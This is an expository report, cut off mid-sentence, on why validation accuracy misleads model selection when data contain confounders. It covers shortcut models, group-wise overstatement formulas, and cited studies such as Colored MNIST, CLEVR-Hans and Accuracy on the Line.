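# Choosing a model when the validation data are confounded: why validation accuracy misleads and which metrics can replace it

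## Data splits, confounders and what is being estimated

In machine learning, model selection means training several candidate models and keeping one. The usual criterion is validation accuracy, the share of correct predictions on labelled examples that were held out of training but come from the same source as the training data. This works well as long as the model is later used on the same kind of data. It can fail badly when the collected data contain a confounder, a feature that correlates with the correct answer in those data but doesn't determine it. A model can then score well by predicting from that feature, and lose its accuracy once the feature changes or disappears.

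### Training, validation and test data

To build a program that recognises birds in photographs, a developer starts with a collection of correctly labelled photographs. Standard practice is to split the collection at random into training, validation and test data. A training algorithm uses the training data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers, often millions of them, that turn a photograph into a prediction. The developer uses the validation data to choose among the resulting models. The developer leaves the test data untouched until that choice is final, then uses them to estimate how well the chosen model predicts. The idea of scoring a model on examples outside its training data is decades old. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) credits the simple version to Devroye and Wagner in 1979.

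Developers use the validation part of the data to make many choices about a model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, list the model's architecture, the strength of regularisation (penalties that keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely), when to stop training, and the threshold above which a score counts as a positive prediction. With neural networks, deciding when to stop usually means picking a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers for up to 300 passes through the training data, computed validation accuracy after each pass, and kept the checkpoint with the highest value. Developers choose hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the training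 algorithm does not adjust itself) in the same way, and often whole training methods too.

When a developer picks the model with the highest validation accuracy, that score on average overestimates the model's true accuracy, even though each candidate's score is an unbiased estimate on its own. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably get lucky. The developer therefore needs separate test data to evaluate the chosen model. Seldin stresses that any data used to choose between models are validation data, whatever the developer calls them. A developer who sees a disappointing test score, tries another kind of model and keeps whichever did better has used the test data as validation data.

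### What validation accuracy guarantees

If one model is trained without any use of the validation data, replacing a validation photograph with a new one from the same source changes neither the model nor, on average, its score. Seldin concludes from this that validation accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on new examples from that source.

How far off a single estimate can be follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value. Write $n$ for the number of validation examples and $\delta$ for the risk of error that the developer will tolerate. Seldin's bound, restated for accuracy, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

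$$\text{accuracy on the source} \;\ge\; \text{validation accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the developer picks the best of $M$ candidates, $\ln(M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound, which then holds for all the candidates at once, including the one selected.

With 200 validation images and a 5% risk, the margin for a single model is about 8.7 percentage points. With 20,000 images, a hundred times as many, it is ten times smaller, at about 0.9 points. Choosing among 300 checkpoints on 200 images widens the margin only to about 14.7 points, because the margin depends on the number of candidates, $M$, only through its logarithm. These are worst-case figures. Typical errors are smaller, and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so 300 of them give fewer than 300 separate chances of a lucky score.

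The $n$ in the formula counts independent examples, which can be far fewer than the number of files. Baygin and colleagues work through a case with 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If segments from the same person correlate at 0.6, the 600 segments provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones.

The held-out bound in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) assumes that the held-out examples are independent of the training data and are drawn independently from the distribution on which we want to know the model's accuracy. A distribution is the long-run mix of inputs and labels that a source produces. The derivation uses no other distribution, so the bound places no limit on how badly the model does elsewhere, even if a developer has two million validation photographs and knows the model's accuracy on their source to within a tenth of a percentage point.

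Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the collection and averages the results, doesn't help either. Baygin and colleagues point out that such an average can be very stable and still measure the wrong thing, because repetition only reduces the scatter around whatever the split measures. In their account, an estimate is meaningful only if the held-out examples reasonably represent the data the model will be used on. A random split can't ensure this, because it makes the three parts alike, so any peculiarity of the collection appears in the training, validation and test data.

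### Confounders and groups

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates one such peculiarity with the task of telling landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. Most photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, and most photographs of landbirds show land. The background is a confounder because it correlates with the label in the collected data, does not determine the label (a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird), and may be missing or differently distributed when the model is in use.

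Whether a feature is a confounder depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the confounder. The photographs and labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to know which feature the label is meant to depend on.

The survey distinguishes two origins for these associations. Some exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and ponds. Others come from how people gathered the data, for instance when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. If an association exists in the world, it may well persist wherever the model is used, and ordinary validation accuracy is then less misleading than it looks. There is much less reason to expect the signature to appear again.

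Delzer and Bender used microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some of it containing breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's more purple. They describe how this difference could become a confounder if one hospital mainly did preventive examinations, so that most of its samples were healthy, while the other specialised in treating breast cancer. A model trained on the pooled images could then separate most healthy samples from most cancerous ones by recognising which laboratory's equipment produced each image.

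To measure the effect of a confounder one needs to sort examples by it. A group is the set of all examples that share one label value and one confounder value, so two classes and a confounder with two values give four groups. An example is aligned if its confounder points to the correct label, and conflicting if its confounder points to the wrong one. Delzer and Bender gave most of their datasets a version with 800 training images, 200 validation images and a very strong confounder. Bird photographs in the same proportions would divide up like this:

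| Group | Type | Share | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 49% | 392 | 98 |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 1% | 8 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 1% | 8 | 2 |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 49% | 392 | 98 |

Treating a confounder as having only two values is often a simplification. Delzer and Bender use a dataset of portraits with an added watermark whose opacity varies continuously, and split the opacity at the halfway point to get a binary confounder label.

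Real collections are also rarely this symmetrical. In a second version of the same datasets, one class is split evenly between the two confounder values and the other is split 98 to 2, so one confounder value predicts the label much better than the other. The one dataset with a natural confounder contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to identify the growth stage from the layers of cells, and the confounder is follicle size. In this dataset, 272 images (18%) are conflicting, compared with 2% in the first version of the other datasets and 26% in the second.

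### Shortcut models

A shortcut model predicts mainly from the confounder. Training readily produces such models because of what Delzer and Bender call simplicity bias. When several features predict the label, neural networks tend to rely on the ones that are easy to fit, and a blue background is easier to fit than the shape of a bill. The few conflicting training images do little to prevent this, because a large network can memorise eight exceptions per group and reach perfect training accuracy while still predicting from the background everywhere else.

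A shortcut model is also called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand questions and do arithmetic. Closer examination showed that Hans was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face, and he could not answer when he could not see the face.

The word "confounder" has an older meaning in the estimation of treatment effects, where it refers to a common cause of treatment and outcome. For example, severe illness makes doctors more likely to treat and patients less likely to recover, which biases the estimated effect of the drug. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) explains another reason model selection is hard in that setting. Each patient either receives the treatment or does not, so no held-out data contain the true individual effects against which to score a model. In the bird problem, every photograph has its correct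 label, and the difficulty comes from the mix of photographs.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends using "confounder" only in its causal sense. In the bird example, the survey would call the bird's own characteristics the confounder, because they cause both where it lives and what kind of bird it is, while the background is the feature behind the shortcut. The objection is fair, but Delzer and Bender, like much of the machine-learning literature, call features such as the background confounders, and this report uses the word in that predictive sense from here on.

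### Three meanings of true test performance

If accuracy on the collected data is the wrong target, something has to replace it. A test set split off at random from the same collection won't do, since it has the same confounder in the same proportions. "True test performance" could mean accuracy under any of three conditions:

- The confounder is independent of the label. Landbirds and waterbirds appear on water equally often.
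- The confounder is absent. Every bird stands in front of a plain studio backdrop.
- The association is reversed. Most landbirds appear on water and most waterbirds on land.

A model that uses only the bird's shape should do about equally well under all three, but a shortcut model's accuracy can vary widely. Suppose a model predicts only from the background, and the test set has equally many landbirds and waterbirds. The model is right half the time if background and label are independent, and 2% of the time if the 49/1/1/49 proportions are reversed. Its accuracy on plain backdrops depends on how it handles an input unlike anything in its training data. It might label every bird a landbird, and again be right half the time. A different model might predict from the background when there is one and from the bird's shape otherwise. It could be almost perfect on plain backdrops but right only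 half the time on ordinary photographs where background and label are independent. So ranking candidates by accuracy with the confounder removed may select a different model than ranking them by accuracy with the confounder present but uninformative.

Reversal is the harshest of these conditions for a shortcut model, so it is a useful stress test. But it has a defect as a standard for choosing models, because a model with the opposite shortcut, one that labels every bird on land a waterbird, would score 98%. Under independence, the background carries no information about the label, so neither shortcut helps. Unless stated otherwise, true test performance therefore means accuracy where the confounder is independent of the label, or unconfounded test accuracy for short.

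Delzer and Bender built most of their test sets with the same number of images in every group, so that plain test accuracy is the unconfounded accuracy. Each group has 400 images in a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, 1,700 in the tissue dataset and 4,850 in the watermarked portraits. One dataset they couldn't balance has blond hair as the label and the person's gender as the confounder. Its smallest group has only 165 of the 20,260 test images, so weighting the four groups equally requires averaging their separate accuracies.

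## How a confounded validation set overstates accuracy and picks the wrong model

Validation accuracy weights aligned and conflicting examples by their share of the validation data, while unconfounded test accuracy weights them equally. A shortcut model does well on aligned examples and badly on conflicting ones, so its validation accuracy rises with the share of aligned examples.

### The size of the gap

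Let $s$ be the share of aligned examples in the validation data, $a$ the model's accuracy on them, and $c$ its accuracy on the conflicting ones. Then

$$\text{validation accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)\,c.$$

When the confounder is independent of the label and the two classes are equally common, half of all examples are aligned, and the unconfounded accuracy is $(a+c)/2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

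$$\text{overstatement} = \left(s-\tfrac12\right)(a-c).$$

The first factor depends only on the data and the second mostly on the model. The overstatement is zero if aligned and conflicting examples are equally common, or if the model does equally well on both. The formula assumes that only the proportions change between collection and use, not the images within each group. If the two aligned groups differ in size or accuracy, or the two conflicting groups do, the overstatement has to be calculated group by group. Validation accuracy exceeds the plain average of the four group accuracies by $\sum_g (w_g-\tfrac14)A_g$, where $w_g$ is a group's share of the validation data and $A_g$ is the model's accuracy in that group.

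Two hypothetical classifiers label the bird photographs, where $s = 0.98$. One relies almost entirely on the background, while the other relies on the bird and is wrong 8% of the time regardless of the background.

| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | Validation accuracy | Unconfounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | 100% | 5% | 98.1% | 52.5% |
| Sound model | 92% | 92% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

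A developer who selects by validation accuracy picks the shortcut model, which scores 6 points higher on the validation set but almost 40 points lower when the background is uninformative. The shortcut model has the higher validation accuracy whenever $s + 0.05(1-s) > 0.92$, or when $s$ exceeds about 0.916.

More generally, suppose the shortcut model is better on aligned examples and the sound model is better on conflicting ones. The shortcut model wins on validation data if

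$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{c_{\text{sound}}-c_{\text{shortcut}}}{a_{\text{shortcut}}-a_{\text{sound}}}.$$

Here the shortcut model scores 87 points lower than the sound model on conflicting examples and 8 points higher on aligned ones, so it has the higher validation accuracy if aligned examples outnumber conflicting ones by more than about 11 to 1. If the sound model were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 94 to 1, and the developer would choose correctly at $s = 0.98$. The risk of picking the wrong model is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where even a sound model makes a fair number of mistakes.

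A single model with a high validation score can also have a wide range of unconfounded accuracies. At $s = 0.98$, a model that scores 98.1% can have an unconfounded accuracy of 52.5% if nearly all its errors are on conflicting examples, or 99% if none of them are.

The classifiers that Delzer and Bender trained on their 98-to-2 datasets were close to the bad end of that range. The coloured-squares model, for which the confounder is background brightness, scored 97.5% on validation data and 51.1% on the balanced test set. The lymph-node tissue model scored 99.0% and 55.3%. One can calculate from the reported group accuracies that the squares model misclassified all four conflicting validation images and only one of the other 196. The tissue model made two validation errors, so it lost only one percentage point of accuracy even though it misclassified every image in one of the four groups,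 a conflicting group with two images.

The overstatement was smaller for blond hair, where the confounder is gender. Accuracy was 92.0% on the validation data and averaged 72.7% across the test groups. Delzer and Bender think this is because gender is a more complicated visual feature than brightness, and so harder to use as a shortcut. In the formula, $a - c$ is about 40 points for blond hair and 97 for the squares.

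### The follicle images

Delzer and Bender chose the 98-to-2 split themselves. The association in the follicle images is natural and weaker, but still strong enough to mislead. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that toxicologists use these images to test whether a chemical harms the development of egg cells. They give the chemical to rats, count the follicles of each type in the ovaries of the rats' female offspring, and compare the counts with those from the offspring of untreated rats. Counting by hand is slow, so researchers are interested in using a classifier.

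A follicle is an egg cell and the granulosa cells around it. In a primordial follicle, the granulosa cells form a single flattened layer, and a growing follicle has at least one more layer. Follicles also get bigger as they develop, so size is the confounder.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule that classifies follicles by size alone, labeling every small one primordial and every large one growing, is right for 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. It is 100% accurate on small primordial and large growing follicles and 0% accurate on large primordial and small growing ones, so its average accuracy across the four groups is 50%. A model that used the cell layers and was 80% accurate in every group would have a lower validation accuracy than this rule.

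Averaging accuracy over the two classes, a common correction when one class is larger, doesn't reveal the rule's flaw either. The rule gets 83% of primordial and 80% of growing follicles right, so it looks like a decent classifier with no particular weakness. But if a chemical made follicles smaller without holding back their development, the rule would classify too many of the treated animals' follicles as primordial, and the toxicologists would see an effect on development that wasn't there.

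The network that Delzer and Bender trained on these images did better than the size rule, so it evidently used more than size. It scored 89.3% on the validation data, but it averaged 79.2% across the groups and scored 54.2% in the worst one. Validation accuracy therefore overstated its average group accuracy by about 10 points.

### More data, cross-validation and early stopping

Collecting more validation data from the same source makes the estimate of $s\,a + (1-s)\,c$ more precise, but it can make the choice of model worse. If the two invented bird classifiers err independently of each other, the sound one scores higher by luck about 4% of the time on 50 validation images. The chance is well under 1% on 200 images and negligible on 20,000, so with enough data the developer picks the wrong model virtually every time. A larger set does contain more conflicting examples, which are useful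 to someone who can identify them, but their weight in the overall accuracy is still only 2%.

Cross-validation has the same problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning from several data sources at once, points out that two random subsets of a large dataset follow the same distribution. Each fold therefore has roughly the same $s$.

Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score, can miss a sounder checkpoint from earlier in training because the developer ranks checkpoints by the same weighted sum. At $s = 0.98$, one point of accuracy on aligned examples counts as much as 49 points on conflicting ones. The developer would therefore discard a checkpoint that was 90 points better than a later one on conflicting photographs but two points worse on aligned ones. Delzer and Bender used early stopping to select all the classifiers described above,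 and those for squares and tissue were barely better than chance on balanced data.

### When there are no conflicting examples

At $s = 1$, validation accuracy equals $a$. The validation data then contain no information about $c$, so no metric computed from them can recover it.

Suppose one model classifies by the bird and another by the background, and the two agree on every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. If the validation set contains only these two groups, any metric computed from labels and predictions alone will be the same for both models. This includes accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses. If the models also report the same confidence on these images, metrics that use confidence will match too. Recording the background of each photograph doesn't help, because the validation set has no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land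 on which to measure accuracy.

A model with perfect validation accuracy could therefore have an unconfounded accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. If two candidates differ on aligned examples, a metric can rank them, but only by their performance on those examples. In the invented case, the shortcut model scores 100% and the other model scores 92%, so the shortcut model again ranks first.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) extends the argument beyond a single collection. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from X-rays by how the patient was positioned, and positioning correlates with the diagnosis in every hospital where the model can be tested. The model would pass external validation (testing on data from other institutions) because external validation only detects reliance on features whose association with the label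 varies from place to place.

A researcher can still get around this by manipulating the image, or by finding a population in which the association is known to break, such as a ward that images all patients, sick or healthy, in one fixed position. Both approaches need someone who already knows which manipulations alter the disease itself or where the association breaks, and validation scores don't provide that knowledge. Bender and colleagues get it from a teacher who judges explanations of the model's predictions, and they apply their method even to portraits in which the confounder always occurs with the label.

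### Datasets with confounded validation data and unconfounded test data

Someone who builds the images can measure what validation data of this kind conceal. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images:

- Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training and validation image, and has a random colour in the test images.
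- Scenes in the second class contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation images, and may be metal or rubber in the test images.
- Scenes in the third class contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. This class has no confounder.

The validation set therefore has no conflicting examples for the first two classes. The paper compares a standard image network with a neuro-symbolic model, which turns the picture into a list of objects and their attributes and then classifies the list. Each model also has a second version, trained with simulated user feedback about which objects or attributes should matter.

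| Model | Confounded validation accuracy | Unconfounded test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network with feedback | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Neuro-symbolic model with feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Without feedback, the image network leads the neuro-symbolic model by one point on validation data and trails it by 11 on test data. This is the same ranking reversal as in the bird example, but in trained models. The neuro-symbolic model with feedback comes first on both sets, so a developer choosing among all four models by validation accuracy would still have picked the best one. But the second-best model on test data comes last on validation data. The four models are within 1.5 points of each other on validation data and span 21 points on test data. A confounded validation set doesn't always produce a reversal. In the larger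 version of the dataset, which has seven classes, ranking the four models by validation accuracy gave almost the right order, with only two models swapped, and those were 0.01 points apart.

The neuro-symbolic model without feedback classified only 53% of the first class correctly on test images, which means it averaged about 96% on the other two. It had evidently learned to rely on the grey cube and largely ignored the metal sphere. *Right for the Right Concept* reports that the image network also had trouble mainly with the grey cube. Both confounders were perfectly associated with their class in the collected data, so a developer could not have told from the validation scores which of them the models were using.

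One might pool data from sources with different confounders, hoping they cancel out. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConCon, a dataset that shows when this works. It has three batches of similar images, and in each the model must decide whether an image contains both a sphere and a small cube. Every positive image also contains a blue object in the first batch, a metal one in the second, and a large one in the third. No negative image contains its own batch's confounder.

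In one version of ConCon, each confounder appears only in its own batch. Busch and colleagues trained a network on all three batches together, and it scored about 100% on held-out images with the confounders and 50.0%, which is chance, on images without them. The same kind of network reached 97% when they trained it on unconfounded images, so the task itself wasn't too hard. The rule "contains something blue, metal or large" is correct for all three batches, so the network could fit the pooled data without learning about spheres and cubes.

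In the other version, the negative images of the first batch may contain a metal or large object, and likewise for the other batches. The combined rule then fails, and joint training reached 95.7% accuracy on unconfounded images. The same network scored between 98% and 99% on held-out confounded images, slightly below the one that had learned nothing useful. The benefit of pooling sources depends on whether some of them contain counterexamples to the other sources' confounders.

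*SpurBreast* (Won, 2025) does the same with real medical images, sampling breast MRI scans so that features such as the patient's ethnicity correlate with the presence of a tumour in the training and validation data but not in the test data.

### When the confounder predicts better than the real feature

In the examples so far, a perfect sound model would at least tie with the best shortcut model on validation data, since a classifier that always recognised the bird would get every photograph right. Errors in the labels can take that possibility away. *Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a dataset called Colored MNIST to show this. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and proceeds in three steps:

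1. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random 25% of these labels are flipped. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Each digit is coloured red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that a random share of the colours are swapped. That share is 20% in one part of the training data, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test data.

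A model that recognises digit shapes perfectly is right 75% of the time on all the data, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. A model that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, or 85% overall if the parts are equally large. Held-out data from the same two parts would give the same figures, so the colour model's validation accuracy would be 10 points higher than the shape model's. On the test data, where the association between colour and label is reversed, the colour model is right only 10% of the time. If colour were independent of the label, the colour model would be right half the time and the shape model would still be right 75% of the time.

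On the validation data, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy and shape with 75%. Using both is no more accurate than using colour alone, because the best rule when they disagree is to follow colour. A developer who selects by validation accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer a model that has learned anything about digits. In the paper's experiment, a network trained in the ordinary way had 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images, where it couldn't use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

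Flipping a quarter of the labels simulates a realistic situation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. A doctor may have used information that isn't in the photograph, so the mark can improve a prediction beyond what the lesion's appearance allows. The most accurate model on such data therefore has to use the ink. But in practice the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis, before the doctor has marked the lesion.

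### Models that validation accuracy can't tell apart

D'Amour and colleagues call cases like the ink marks structural failures, because a sound model cannot have the best validation accuracy. They argue that in many other applications, the relevant features predict the label well enough for a sound model to score as high as any other, but many unsound models would score as high too. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary details determine which of these models the developer gets.

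To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the standard validation photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so accuracy varied more than twenty times as much between copies.

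Validation accuracy was little help in identifying which copies of the network were most accurate on corrupted images. For every kind of corruption examined, the confidence interval for the correlation between the two accuracies included zero. Validation accuracy was of some use for a larger network tested on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, where its correlation with accuracy on those photographs was 0.47.

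Pixelation isn't a confounder, so this experiment supports the point about ties more than the one about shortcuts. In another experiment that comes closer, they pre-trained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then trained each copy 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. The resulting models had test accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences containing a profession and a gendered pronoun, whose wording makes clear who the pronoun refers to, and compared each model's leanings with the actual percentage of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.26 for some models and as high as 0.51 for others, so the models relied on gender to quite different degrees even though their accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point.

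The same thing can happen when medical equipment changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the last phase of training. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Some of the extra variation would be expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, but a statistical test that accounted for sample size still found more than chance would explain.

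Underspecification is in one respect an easier problem than confounding. If several models have nearly the same validation accuracy, a developer can use another criterion to choose between them and lose almost no validation accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the developer has to be willing to choose a model whose validation accuracy is 10 points lower.

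## When validation accuracy does track accuracy after the confounder changes

In the bird example, validation accuracy fails because one candidate is slightly more accurate than the other on aligned photographs but much less accurate on conflicting ones. Often, though, one candidate is better than another at nearly everything, and validation accuracy then ranks them correctly, even for use on data from another source. There is good evidence that this happens often, but some dispute about what it implies for confounders.

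### A near-linear relation across thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training source, then on shifted data, which posed the same task but came from a different source or had altered images. When they plotted shifted accuracy against original accuracy, with one point per model, the points fell close to a straight line for most pairs of datasets.

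The line is clearest after a probit transformation of both axes. The probit of an accuracy is the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. This stretches the scale near the top, so going from 98% to 99% covers about as much of the axis as going from 50% to 61%.

The table gives the fit for some of the pairs. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

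| Training data | What differs in the shifted data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | New images, collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | New images, collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered household objects | Lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
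| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The models lost accuracy on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. For CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters, stopping training earlier or using as little as 1% of the training images moved a model along the line and hardly ever away from it. Choosing the hyperparameters and stopping point that gave the highest validation accuracy would therefore also have come close to maximising accuracy on the shifted images.

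Miller and colleagues write that if the linear relation holds for the shifts a model will encounter, choosing the best model under those shifts reduces to choosing the best one on the original data. They add that a developer who finds this relation for one shift can reasonably expect it for similar shifts. But they also report several shifts for which it doesn't hold.

The worst case was Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, with one hospital held out for testing. Models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones was only 0.44. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet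 followed a different trend line from networks trained from scratch, so validation accuracy could misrank a pretrained network against one trained from scratch even if it ranks the networks within each group well.

### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line has to appear. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in a space with $d$ features, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and displaces $\mu$ by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained on the original data, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

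$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. With many features the right-hand side is close to zero and all classifiers lie near one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier that is 95% accurate on the original data gets about 87.5% on the shifted data, and one that is 99% accurate gets about 95%.

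The proof assumes that the direction of the displacement is independent of the classifiers. In a space with many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the features a classifier uses, so a displacement in that direction does little harm to any of them. This assumption fails when a confounder loses its association with the label, because the data then shift along a feature that some of the classifiers learned to rely on. Those classifiers lose more accuracy than the rest. Miller and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, and note that the relation can then be far from linear.

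### Models that get worse as validation accuracy rises

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning original and shifted data.) They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, more passes raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

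The differences in original accuracy were small, and some of the patterns are visible only on enlarged plots. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty whenever two members of a set responded to the same features. Among these models, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with original accuracy and then clearly fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the decline because of how they sampled models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal original accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same pattern in a large study of fine-tuned networks and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Some studies keep only the checkpoint with the highest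 validation accuracy from each run. Teney and colleagues point out that these studies can't detect a trade-off, since they discard the checkpoints with lower validation accuracy.

That criticism is weaker against *Accuracy on the Line*, which plotted CIFAR-10 networks after every pass through the training data and found them on the same line throughout. The line is probably real for those data. But the paper doesn't include a set of models trained to rely on different features, and few of its shifts involve a known confounder.

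Teney and colleagues then tried five more datasets with ordinary training methods, ten seeds each, and recorded accuracy after every pass. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four:

- On Waterbirds, artificial composites of birds and backgrounds much like the running example here, the checkpoints with the best original accuracy differed from those with the best worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy in any group).
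- Abstracts of scientific papers, sorted into 172 categories and split by date, showed a similarly clear trade-off.
- For internet comments labelled as toxic or not, the trade-off was pronounced when they fine-tuned the whole language model and minimal when they trained only a last layer.
- In yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

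In the fifth dataset, hospital records used to predict readmission, the correlation was mostly positive.

The yearbook result matters more for model selection than its size suggests, because a correlation describes the whole range of models, including poor ones that no developer would deploy. Developers choose among the best models, which differ little in general quality, so a trade-off can decide the ranking. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a related pattern, in which a spurious correlation in the data bends the plot of one subpopulation's accuracy against another's into a crescent instead of a straight line.

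### How large the trade-off has to be

One can work out when the two accuracies move in opposite directions. Suppose that going from one candidate to another gains one point of accuracy on aligned examples and costs $k$ points on conflicting ones. As before, $s$ is the share of aligned examples in the validation data. Let $t$ be their share in the data the model will meet. Then

$$\text{change in validation accuracy}=s-(1-s)k,\qquad \text{change in test accuracy}=t-(1-t)k.$$

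Validation accuracy rises if $k<s/(1-s)$, and test accuracy falls if $k>t/(1-t)$. When the association is weaker in use than in the collected data, $t$ is smaller than $s$, and the two accuracies move apart exactly when

$$\frac{t}{1-t}<k<\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If $k$ is below this range, the second candidate is better on both counts. If $k$ is above it, the second candidate is worse on both, so validation accuracy is enough to reject it.

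| Case | $s$ | $t$ | The accuracies move apart if $k$ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, association slightly weaker in use | 98% | 90% | 9 and 49 |
| Birds, background independent of label | 98% | 50% | 1 and 49 |
| Birds, association reversed | 98% | 2% | 0.02 and 49 |
| Follicles, size independent of growth stage | 82% | 50% | 1 and 4.5 |

In the bird example, $k$ is about 11 for the change from the sound model to the shortcut model. This value is inside the range when background and label are independent, and also when their association only drops from 98% to 90%. The range's upper limit disappears as $s$ approaches 100%.

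Now suppose the candidates differ in general quality, so that a better one gains on aligned and conflicting examples alike. Then $k$ is negative, and both accuracies rise whatever $s$ and $t$ are. A real set of candidates usually mixes the two kinds of difference. For $t=50\%$, let $R$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' accuracy on conflicting examples divided by that of their accuracy on aligned ones, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between these two accuracies across candidates. Writing out the covariance of validation and test accuracy shows that it is negative only if

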